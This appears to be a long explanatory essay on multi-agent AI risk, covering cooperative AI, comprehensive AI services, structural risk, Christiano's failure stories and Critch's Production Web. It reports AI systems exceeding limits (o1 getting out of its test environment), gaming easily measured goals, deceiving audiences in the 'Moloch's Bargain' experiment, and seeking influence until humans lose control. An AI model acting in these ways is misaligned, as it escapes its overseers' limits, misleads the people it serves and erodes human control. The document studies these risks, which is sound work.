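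Dafoe and colleagues replied with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall. They gave three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and any harm to outsiders is only an indirect effect. Second, gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train harder have about the same chances as before. Third, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones throughout history, from single cells to territorial states.

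The hypothesis depends heavily on the improvements being widely shared. A customer who faces three pricing agents without one of her own gains nothing from their skill at coordinating, and indirect harm to millions of outsiders can easily exceed the direct benefit to three firms. The chess comparison works for threats that only redistribute wealth, but if two parties get better at making binding threats, both may end up worse off, as in a commitment race. For destructive threats, Dafoe and colleagues relied on deterrence, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much more careful with one another. That has been true so far of a few governments with time to talk, but AI systems might be far more numerous and much faster. The historical argument also leaves out the groups that lost.

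Their more practical reply was to look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. A channel for ordinary conversation is fairly safe, because an agent can ignore it if listening does more harm than good. Contracts that need everyone's consent are safer than devices that let one party bind itself alone, because nobody would consent to being threatened. Trusted mediators and tamper-proof recordings make it easier to prove the truth without making it easier to lie. Clifton had the same concern about his own work, writing that insights into credible commitment might make threats more effective. He also mentioned the argument that game theorists did harm during the Cold War by applying idealized models of rationality too naively. Both agendas treated the problem as a research question, and neither offered a rule for deciding what not to publish.

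Even with safer cooperative skills, AI systems could treat humans as outsiders. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given, so perfect bargaining among misaligned systems would count as a success for those systems but could still be a disaster for humanity. Critch had a similar worry when he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score.

### Would capable systems learn to cooperate anyway?

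Another objection is that none of this needs a special field, because companies will want to avoid expensive failed bargains and a system much smarter than a person should see a ruinous conflict coming. In April 2025 the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* made this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It proposed that a system avoid modeling its rival until it has made its own commitment, so that the rival's plans can't influence it. Within days its author had found a potentially fatal flaw and fallen back on a weaker claim, that the method might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

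Kokotajlo answered the general argument by saying that a race to commit pushes systems to decide before they have become wise. A system might later understand why its early commitment was a mistake and still be unable to undo it. Its developers could also make the mistake for it, by training it to reject any offer below what they consider fair. Dafoe and colleagues made the milder point that cooperation often relies on conventions and protocols that are hard to change once everyone uses them, so early AI systems could pass bad ones on to later systems.

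Companies' incentives are also weaker than the objection assumes. A company does want its agent to reach agreements, but on its own terms, and it bears only part of the loss when talks fail. In the $100 example, a developer that expects most other models to accept 30 will make more money by selling one that demands 70. If enough developers expect this, their models will keep failing to agree, even though each negotiates as toughly as its customers wanted.

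## Services, structural risk and gradual loss of control: three proposals of early 2019

If a developer sells a stubborn AI negotiator because customers want one, and talks then collapse, it is hard to call the result either misuse or malfunction, because the developer meant no harm and the product worked as intended. Between January and March 2019, before either agenda on cooperation appeared, three publications offered other ways to think about such cases. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that a technology can cause disasters by changing people's incentives. Paul Christiano described how humans might gradually lose control to many AI systems they had deliberately deployed.

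### Superintelligence without a superintelligent agent

Drexler was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing superintelligence as a mind with goals of its own. Existing AI systems performed tasks for people, and he saw no reason why much better ones should be different. He called his alternative *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), a collection of systems that could together do any task people wanted, including developing new services.

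A service is a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. It typically has to deliver a definite result with limited time and resources. Drexler's main example was translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. But if developers trained it for both quality and efficiency, it would devote all its computation to the text it was translating, and would have no use for money or for surviving beyond the task.

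Many researchers expected a superintelligent agent because they imagined an AI system improving itself until it left humans behind. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on January 3, condensed his answer into a few lines. With some detail from the longer report, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips.
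2. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate these tasks too, one at a time.
3. Each task that researchers automate speeds up AI research and so makes the remaining ones easier to automate.
4. At the end of this process, developers can quickly produce a service for almost anything a client requests.

The development process as a whole has the general ability, so no single program needs to have it or to rewrite itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

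Drexler also separated learning from doing. People learn from their own experience, but a company can collect data from a thousand self-driving cars, train one improved version centrally, test it and install it in every car. The fleet gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one car. The software stays fixed between updates, so the cars on the road run the version the company tested.

Drexler thought this approach could avoid some standard disaster scenarios. Nate Soares of MIRI had imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody would need to hand over cancer research as one task. Separate systems could model cells, design experiments and compare proposals, while physicians and regulators kept control of clinical trials. Developers could also reward some systems for finding flaws in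 what others proposed.

Services could still be dangerous. Criminals and armies could use them, companies could sell addictive ones, and connected services might start to behave like an agent nobody had designed. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought people would probably build unsafe agents eventually unless somebody prevented it. He hoped services would come first, so that people facing a dangerous agent would have superhuman help with security.

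### Would agents outcompete services?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already given reasons to doubt that people would refrain from building agents. In Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, a "tool" gives people information and leaves the action to them, while an "agent" acts on its own. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed, and a rival without an overseer will beat it. People may also eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", played by teams of people and computers, humans once helped by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Branwen, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

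Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. And an agent can always imitate a tool by only giving answers, provided it has learned when acting does not help.

This weakens Drexler's proposal less than it seems to, because his services include agents. A self-driving car, for example, acts without asking permission, but its job ends at the destination. Drexler accepted that the need for speed would lead people to hand over tactical decisions, such as those in high-frequency trading and missile defense, but he denied that it would lead them to hand over strategic ones, where quality matters more. He argued that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that leaders would want to keep their authority.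 But a leader who can't tell which option is best contributes very little by choosing. Drexler suggested that a decision-maker in a hurry could scan the options and make a "quick, gut choice", which is a weak form of control.

On January 12, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler over several months, raised a different difficulty in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He used his own essay as an example. While writing it, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he did not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Since people use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, he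 also thought it would often be cheaper to build those abilities once, in one system.

The services also need a coordinator. Ngo pointed out that a system able to assign work to all the others would need broad knowledge and the ability to carry out long plans, so it would look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. He expected Drexler to answer that the coordinator could consist of bounded services. If so, they disagreed mainly about whether such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

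Ngo added, less confidently, that safety researchers should focus on agents even if services come first, because agents are more dangerous. If agents posed a 50% risk and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove five percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine tenths would remove only four and a half. The conclusion would change if work on services were much easier or the gap between the risks were smaller.

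### Services and the AI agents of 2026

The AI agents that companies deploy in 2026 have features of both pictures. A programmer typically gives a coding agent a bounded job, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and stops. It may give parts of the work to other copies of the same model. Developers train the model centrally and usually leave its learned parameters fixed between releases. AI does a growing share of the research that leads to the next model, but no model rewrites itself. All this is close to what Drexler described.

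Drexler expected the services to be separate systems. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) illustrated this with a service that runs presidential campaigns, which could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet. In 2026 people can ask the same model to help with both campaigns and rocket design. Drexler had seen no compelling reason to train one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, whereas Ngo had correctly predicted that shared abilities would favor a single system. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had weakened his argument, though he still thought that the way people used them fitted his model of AI services well.

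Branwen's economic prediction has also held up, since companies now sell both systems that give advice and systems that do the work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies build agents because their customers want them. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model, faced with a broken test, got out of its test environment to fix it. This is a problem for Drexler's argument, which relied heavily on tasks being bounded. The task had a clear end, but the model still went beyond the limits its developers had intended. However, o1 was trying to finish its assignment, which is very different from pursuing an open-ended goal of its own.

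### Structural risk

In early 2019, analysts usually divided AI risks into *misuse*, in which someone uses AI unethically, and *accidents*, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on February 11, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on the person or machine that took it. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make choices.

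Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the railways of 1914 to illustrate structural risk. On one prominent account of the First World War, armies depended on interlocking railway timetables, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and many of the decisions were defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

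Their main example for AI was nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. Countries protect this ability partly by hiding missiles on submarines. If AI becomes good enough at interpreting sensor data, it might reveal where the submarines are.

Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose two countries are in a crisis and neither loses anything if both wait. While the submarines stay hidden, any attack leads to full retaliation, and each country loses 100. An attacker is therefore certain to lose 100, while a country that waits loses 100 only if the other attacks, so both should wait. Now suppose better sensors let a country that attacks first destroy most of its enemy's submarines. The attacker loses only 30 from the weakened retaliation, and its victim still loses 100. Waiting is now better only if the chance of being attacked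 is below 30%. Each government knows the other is making the same calculation, which gives both a reason to raise their estimate of that chance.

In this example, the sensors work perfectly, both governments would rather have peace, and the war need not involve autonomous weapons. Replacing one leader with a more cautious one would help only if the other country noticed and believed that the new leader was more cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Here the steepness comes from the drop from 100 to 30. The countries could reverse that drop by making their missiles harder to find or by agreeing to limit tracking. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defenses, which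 left both open to retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was. Much depends on how much the sensors miss. If even one surviving submarine could destroy a dozen cities, the loss from attacking first would still be nearly 100, so there would be little temptation to do it.

Existing incentives can also make AI systems less safe. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing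 the division. Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the pressures on engineers also have to change, which governments often bring about through regulation and liability law.

This is harder between countries, because no authority stands above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had said he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. If every country takes this position, whether they refrain depends largely on whether each can be sure that the others are holding back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted more social scientists and historians involved in AI policy, and an early start on norms that countries could monitor and enforce.

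### Is the idea too loose?

The same article applied the structural perspective to monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy as well as nuclear war. A term that covers so much may not help anyone decide what to do. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) said they had been confused themselves about where the category ended. They proposed treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much changing people's incentives would help in a particular case, compared with other measures.

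They also separated AI risks that have structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from dangers that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. A commenter liked this distinction but objected to describing the crash simply as an accident, since the engineers had chosen to put appearances ahead of safety. Clarke replied that he had come to find the abstraction mostly confusing, and preferred to remember that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture. The discussion also included an alternative from law, a scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to genuine accident.

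Structural risk is too vague a category to use for setting priorities. The first-strike case avoids this problem because it specifies whose incentives change, what changes them and what could change them back. An analyst who can't supply these details has probably not found anything to act on yet. Andrew Critch also objected, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), that Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid little attention to the feedback loops that keep harmful processes going.

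### "What failure looks like"

In *What failure looks like*, published in March, Christiano (2019) described the two problems he considered most important if people fail to solve intent alignment. He began by rejecting the stereotype of one powerful AI system that takes its creators by surprise.

The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, a machine can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Christiano expected machine learning to make society far better at the first kind of task than at the second.

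Suppose, for example, a city uses AI to fight crime and judges it by the number of crimes people report. At first the system sends patrols to the right places and crime really falls. Later it learns that discouraging complaints is an easier way to lower the number. Officials notice and start surveying people about how safe they feel, so the system learns to create a false sense of security. Every fix relies on another measurement, and eventually nobody understands the system well enough to design the next fix.

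Christiano thought something similar could happen to companies, investors and lawmakers at once, a scenario he called "going out with a whimper". There would be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and educated observers could reasonably disagree about whether there was a problem. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the end, human intentions would have little influence on the future.

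People do fix bad measurements. In 2012, YouTube switched from favoring videos that attracted clicks to favoring those that people kept watching. Watch time was also a flawed proxy, as Christiano's story would predict, but the company did notice the old problem and correct it. His scenario requires people to become less able to make such corrections as the systems become more complex. That is plausible, but he gave little argument for it.

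The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought power for its own purposes would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to be given more responsibility. Selecting systems that seem nice does not solve the problem, since seeming nice is then the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce power-seeking systems. He was concerned that many different goals would make influence useful, but training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

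At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly do useful work. The danger comes when society depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to misbehave, which would worsen the disruption and cause others to fail. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from controlling what was left than from continuing to cooperate. They would not need a secret agreement, because the same events would change all their incentives. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", but he also described a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. He noted that if people are good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

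### How the proposals differ

The three proposals, with Christiano's two parts shown separately, differ in who is involved, whether the individual systems are misaligned and what would prevent the harm:

| | Humans and AI systems | Are individual systems misaligned? | What would prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive services | Many clients and many services, from one developer or several | Usually not, though connected services might act like a misaligned agent | Bounded tasks, separate testing, systems that check each other, human control of strategy |
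| Structural risk | Usually several people, companies or countries, with any number of systems | Not necessarily | Regulation, liability, treaties and other changes to incentives |
| Optimizing what is easy to measure | Most of society and very many systems | Yes, they pursue a measurement instead of what people want | Training systems to pursue goals that are hard to measure |
| Influence-seeking systems | Most of society and very many systems | Yes, they want influence for their own ends | Training that avoids or detects such systems, and less dependence on automation |

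Christiano stayed closest to the older framing. His stories contain millions of systems, but he traced the harm to a failure of intent alignment, which he had defined for one system and one operator. He wrote that with a fast enough take-off, basically the same problems would occur inside a single AI lab. Clarke and Whittlestone nevertheless listed his first story among the risks with structural causes, because competition pushes capable and well-meaning people to hand over control. The two descriptions are compatible, since competition explains why people would deploy systems they don't fully trust, and misalignment explains why this would hurt them. But they imply different work, because an AI lab can look for better training methods on its own, whereas it needs its rivals' cooperation to reduce the pressure to compete.

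All three proposals bear on a case that Ngo raised against Drexler. In it, a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out. In Drexler's view, she can still choose from a menu of good options. A structural analysis suggests that competition may prevent this, because rivals who skip this step will move faster. The company may then give its AI systems a simple goal like maximizing shareholder value, the kind of easily measured goal that worried Christiano. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Critch's Production Web, published two years later, largely describes what happens if every company does this.

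## Failure through interacting automated processes: the Production Web

On March 31, 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. His November 2020 post had urged researchers to study situations with many people and many AI systems, but had not described concretely how such a situation could lead to extinction. The new post described several ways this could happen and used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for what they have in common.

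Critch illustrated a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP) with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if something distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because, although someone has to choose the route and the rest have to follow, it hardly matters who does which, and people may swap roles on the way.

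Critch pointed out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. He suspected that some routes to extinction are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society around it.

### The story

The first version of the *Production Web* begins with a useful product:

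1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a business's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly and even settle conflicts.
2. Companies that automate their management work faster and strike more deals. The others fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.
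3. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they no longer need anything from companies outside the web. One of them automates engineering too, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.
4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. The public enjoys a flood of cheap goods. This also protects the companies in court, because American antitrust law mostly asks whether consumers are worse off.
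5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong objectives, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humans die out.

Critch then retold the story with different actors:

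| Version | What people automate first | How the companies escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Management, then engineering | They stop using banks, and regulators can't follow their dealings |
| Engineering first | Programming, then management | As above |
| Banks adapt | Management, then engineering | Banks automate too, and countries with loose rules attract the companies |
| Autonomous organizations | Bargaining between businesses | Gifts and favorable news win over the public before governments act |

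In the third version, regulators do better for a while. They require the companies and their banks to report how they spend money and how the spending will benefit society. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. When some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

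The last version takes little more than a year. A company that wants people to use its new currency releases free bargaining software. Developers use it to build *decentralized autonomous organizations* (DAOs), businesses run by software instead of managers. Five DAOs exist after 30 days and dozens after 60. They arrange deals for a share of the profits, do their own AI research, and set up anonymous news sites that leak true but damaging information about companies, which makes the companies more eager to deal with the DAOs. One DAO builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each factory building five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none of them ran out of materials.

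These three DAOs avoid war by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Dafoe and colleagues would have recognized this arrangement as successful cooperation, though it leaves humans out entirely.

### Two flash wars

Critch applied the same method to war. In his *Flash War* stories, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In one version, the systems automatically answer any apparent attack with all-out annihilation. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to respond the same way. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Replacing the machines with people changes little because the countries still rely on huge threats to deter each other.

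Judging by history, the choice between people and machines matters more than this. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. An automatic system might have passed the warning on. But human judgement may only delay disaster. If officers correctly dismiss nine out of ten false alarms, the chance that they dismiss ten in a row is about 35%.

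### What the retellings can show

Critch's method resembles an experiment in which he changes who carries out a step and checks whether the ending changes. If the ending stays the same, its cause must be something the versions share, not the identity of that actor. For the Production Web, he thought the cause was competitive pressure to produce. He described this pressure as a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does. A company that automates less than its rivals loses business to them, so production moves back toward automation. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing whether managers or engineers will be replaced first.

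But the versions share more than competition. The companies' true objectives are always large, opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned for business success, and governments always act too late. Critch never varied these conditions, so the retellings can't show which of them causes the harm. (Paul Christiano and others blamed the objectives, and readers of the post argued mainly about whether the companies' AI systems were really aligned.) Critch also wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement shows what he found plausible, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

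He offered two explanations of the disaster. In the *agent-focused* explanation, many actors together destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. This explanation suggests giving every actor a strong preference against pushing humans aside. In the *agent-agnostic* explanation, competitive pressure creates processes that gradually exclude humans from controlling the world and then from existing. This explanation suggests lowering the pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

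Critch compared the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body correctly, and he thought both remedies were arguably necessary. The first remedy has to reach every important actor, since a company without the right preferences could take business from those that have them. The second can work despite some bad actors, but somebody needs enough authority to change the rules for everyone. Critch acknowledged that defining a tolerable level of pressure in any particular industry would take more work.

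### Agents, accidents and races to the bottom

Critch advised against reading the post as if a RAAP were an agent with a will of its own, and with good reason. A market, for example, has no plans and can't look for a way round an obstacle as an agent can, so it gets round one only if some company in it finds a way. For readers who wanted to think of a RAAP as an agent anyway, Critch gave an informal definition, in which the agent's boundary cuts across those of the people and machines that carry it out, and the agent tends to keep working if someone interferes with one of them.

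A RAAP can include an accident, as in the Flash War stories. More reliable sensors would make such a war less likely, but the malfunction is fatal only because both countries have promised to annihilate each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call these promises a structural risk. Critch also imagined a slow war in which both sides reluctantly build more and more killer robots until nobody is left. This war requires no malfunction, but because it is slow, peacemakers would have more chances to step in.

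Races to the bottom are one kind of RAAP. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled, any team that keeps its safety standards may lose to a less careful one. Not all RAAPs are races, as the walk to the restaurant shows, and some are useful. Critch endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for private regulators to compete at controlling AI risks, which he saw as an attempt to create a protective RAAP. He also admired "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers, whose routines keep dangerous work safe even as the crew changes.

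Competition can also raise standards. Critch cited 2020 work by Will Hunt that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and concluded that competition is likely to work differently across industries. Airlines, for example, have good reason to compete without cutting safety, because passengers hear about crashes and regulators can ground planes. Forecasters therefore have to consider what customers can see and what the law punishes, as well as how hard companies compete.

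### "Moloch" and the ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had described similar processes in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He asked who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and imagined a country with two rules. All citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all must help kill anyone who breaks or speaks out against either rule. Nobody wants the rules, but disobeying them is dangerous, and they would remain in force even if any citizen, including the leader, were replaced. Alexander named the force behind such traps after Moloch, an ancient god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, because thinking of the system as a person makes it obvious that it isn't one.

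Alexander also gave four reasons why these traps have not already ruined everything. People often have more resources than they need to survive, there are physical limits to how hard anyone can work, companies have to please customers and attract workers, and laws and customs help people coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken the first three. In the Production Web, the need to please customers continues to protect people until very late, and the cheap goods that result are one reason nobody stops the companies.

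Alexander's 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?* comes even closer to Critch's story. It describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, instead of selling to parents who drive their children to soccer practice, the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The early replacements all increase profits, but by the end the company has nothing to do with what any person wants.

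Alexander was unsure whether a whole economy could end up like this. He imagined a steel company and a mining-robot company that buy only from each other and grow forever. But he reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people, and the next ones to those companies, so all demand should lead back to humans unless a closed loop forms by accident. Ownership should also lead back to humans, since they provide the original investment.

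Alexander saw one other way for humans to drop out. If there were a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a consumer, and each layer slightly distorted what the one below it wanted, the distortions might add up. For example, if each layer faithfully passed on 99% of what it received, only about 37% would be left after a hundred layers. He did not expect an ascended economy, however, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory first.

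Critch credited Alexander with the idea, but he wanted to stress how little it matters who carries out each step. The closed loop is also less accidental in his version, because automated companies have a reason to prefer trading with one another, since they trade faster. Alexander's point about ownership is harder to answer. The web companies presumably still have human shareholders, and Critch did not explain how they lose their claim on what the companies produce.

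### What sociology added

Critch thanked Thomas Krendl Gilbert for interdisciplinary feedback and help with the concept. Gilbert was a doctoral student at Berkeley who had just written about the political economy of self-driving cars, in a white paper announced in CHAI's *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021). (CHAI is Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.)

Critch borrowed from sociology the idea of a *field*, roughly a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains what people want and do. A manager under pressure from a field to automate a department may experience that pressure as ambition. In Critch's summary, mechanisms (the rules by which people interact) cause fields, which in turn cause RAAPs.

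Sociologists don't necessarily see fields as so stable. In *The Gist of It*, the opening chapter of one of the books Critch cited, Fligstein and McAdam set out to explain how people and groups bring about change as well as stability. Their approach leaves more room for a determined group to reform an industry from within.

In the comments on Critch's post, Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, defined "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. To explain a market disaster, he would ask whether there are monopolies, whether companies have captured their regulators and whether workers have unions, before asking what any particular firm did. He thought the most likely path to multipolar failure was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies.

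This could help with the fourth step of the Production Web, where low prices protect the companies in court. But it is in tension with Critch's remedy, which was less competitive pressure and more agreement. Antitrust authorities usually try to increase competition and are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back. The new grounds would have to let companies cooperate on safety without letting them fix prices.

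Gilbert (2021) argued in the dissertation *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that new technology changes the roles themselves. There were no "jaywalkers" until cars took over the streets, and self-driving cars will create new activities that nobody can fully anticipate. Critch's retellings keep the roles of manager, engineer and banker fixed and change who fills them. If automation replaces these roles with unfamiliar ones, it becomes much harder to predict which changes a process would survive.

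### How efficient would companies have to be?

The post was popular on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. One reviewer there called it among the most important ever written on AI disaster scenarios and had made everyone they mentored study it. But the reviewer doubted an assumption behind nearly all the stories, that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. They argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel against automation. They expected that more work on the scenarios could fix most of these problems. Another reader thought the post was well written but a distraction, because the biggest problems do involve agency.

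The efficiency assumption matters more at some steps than at others. Management software can spread slowly without changing the outcome. The self-sufficient web does not need to include every company, but it does need at least one automated supplier of each essential input, or it would still depend on people. This requirement is difficult to meet in some of the industries Critch chose. Utilities are often regulated monopolies, so an inefficient one doesn't lose its customers, and construction needs permits and land that local governments control.

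The most demanding step is that governments fall behind. In the third version, countries with strict rules have to relax them or become unimportant, which assumes that companies can easily do without those countries' markets. A large country could refuse to buy from unregulated companies and accept higher prices, just as countries already spend a great deal on military security.

An efficiency advantage can take a long time to matter. Suppose that automated and human-run companies each start with half of the economy. If the automated ones grow by 10% a year and the others by 5%, the human-run share takes about 99 years to fall to 1%, which gives voters and lawmakers generations to respond. If the rates are 100% and 50%, it takes only about 16 years. The story is therefore much more convincing if AI has already made economic growth extremely fast.

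*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) shows how strong the assumption is in its extreme form. It describes "hyper-competitive" environments, in which AI systems would give up nearly all their original goals to gain influence over others. One condition is that being slightly less competitive than nearby rivals is fatal, and few companies today face competition that harsh.

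*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a related reply to "Meditations on Moloch", rejects that essay's picture of human nature and argues that niceness can win if people are, for example, 95% selfish instead of 100%. This may well be true of people who can reward decency in one another. It is less reassuring about the Production Web, where companies that sacrifice profit for decency may shrink no matter how many people admire them, though they shrink quickly only if the sacrifice is large.

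### Could anyone test the idea?

A concept that fits several stories after the fact may not predict anything. Critch's concept of RAAPs doesn't specify the order of automation, so it did not predict that AI companies would automate much of programming before management, and the opposite order would have fit it equally well. The general trend toward automation doesn't test the concept either, since many people expected that trend without thinking about RAAPs.

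The concept leads to a distinctive prediction about interventions. Suppose a leading company decides to keep humans in charge of its important decisions. If a strong control loop is at work, the company should lose customers to its rivals, and the industry should soon be as automated as it would have been otherwise. If customers instead prefer the cautious company, or other companies copy it, the loop is weak or absent. An analyst who calls something a RAAP should say beforehand which result to expect.

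Critch gave no mathematical model. He thought computer scientists might find the fast stories easier to specify, because machines make more of the decisions in them. Later researchers have studied parts of the problem. Hammond and colleagues compared the spread of AI models to natural selection, with developers, consumers and regulators choosing which models to use, copy or ban. In 2025 *System level safety evaluations* proposed using groups of AI agents to stress-test institutions, for instance by checking whether a society still arrives at accurate beliefs when hostile agents work together.

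The most relevant experiment so far is "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), in which Batu El and James Zou optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when they were instructed to be truthful. The linguist Mark Liberman discussed the experiment in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025).

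El and Zou found the same trade-off in three different settings, as one would expect if competition were the cause. But the increases they reported are relative, which can look dramatic when the starting level is low, and the audiences were simulated. The experiment also had no regulators, no customers who learned to distrust a seller, and no companies that traded with one another. A closer test of Critch's idea would include all three in a simulated market and vary the strength of competition separately from the choice of models. If he is right, changing the models should make little difference as long as competition stays fierce.

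## Would solving the one-human, one-system problem be enough?

Paul Christiano thought that changing the models would make nearly all the difference. He argued that if the automated companies in the Production Web had really been trying to do what their shareholders wanted, the shareholders would have lived. He and Critch debated this at length in the comments on Critch's posts of November 19, 2020 and March 31, 2021. Carl Shulman, who had helped model the race to build AI, joined in, as did Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, and Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research.

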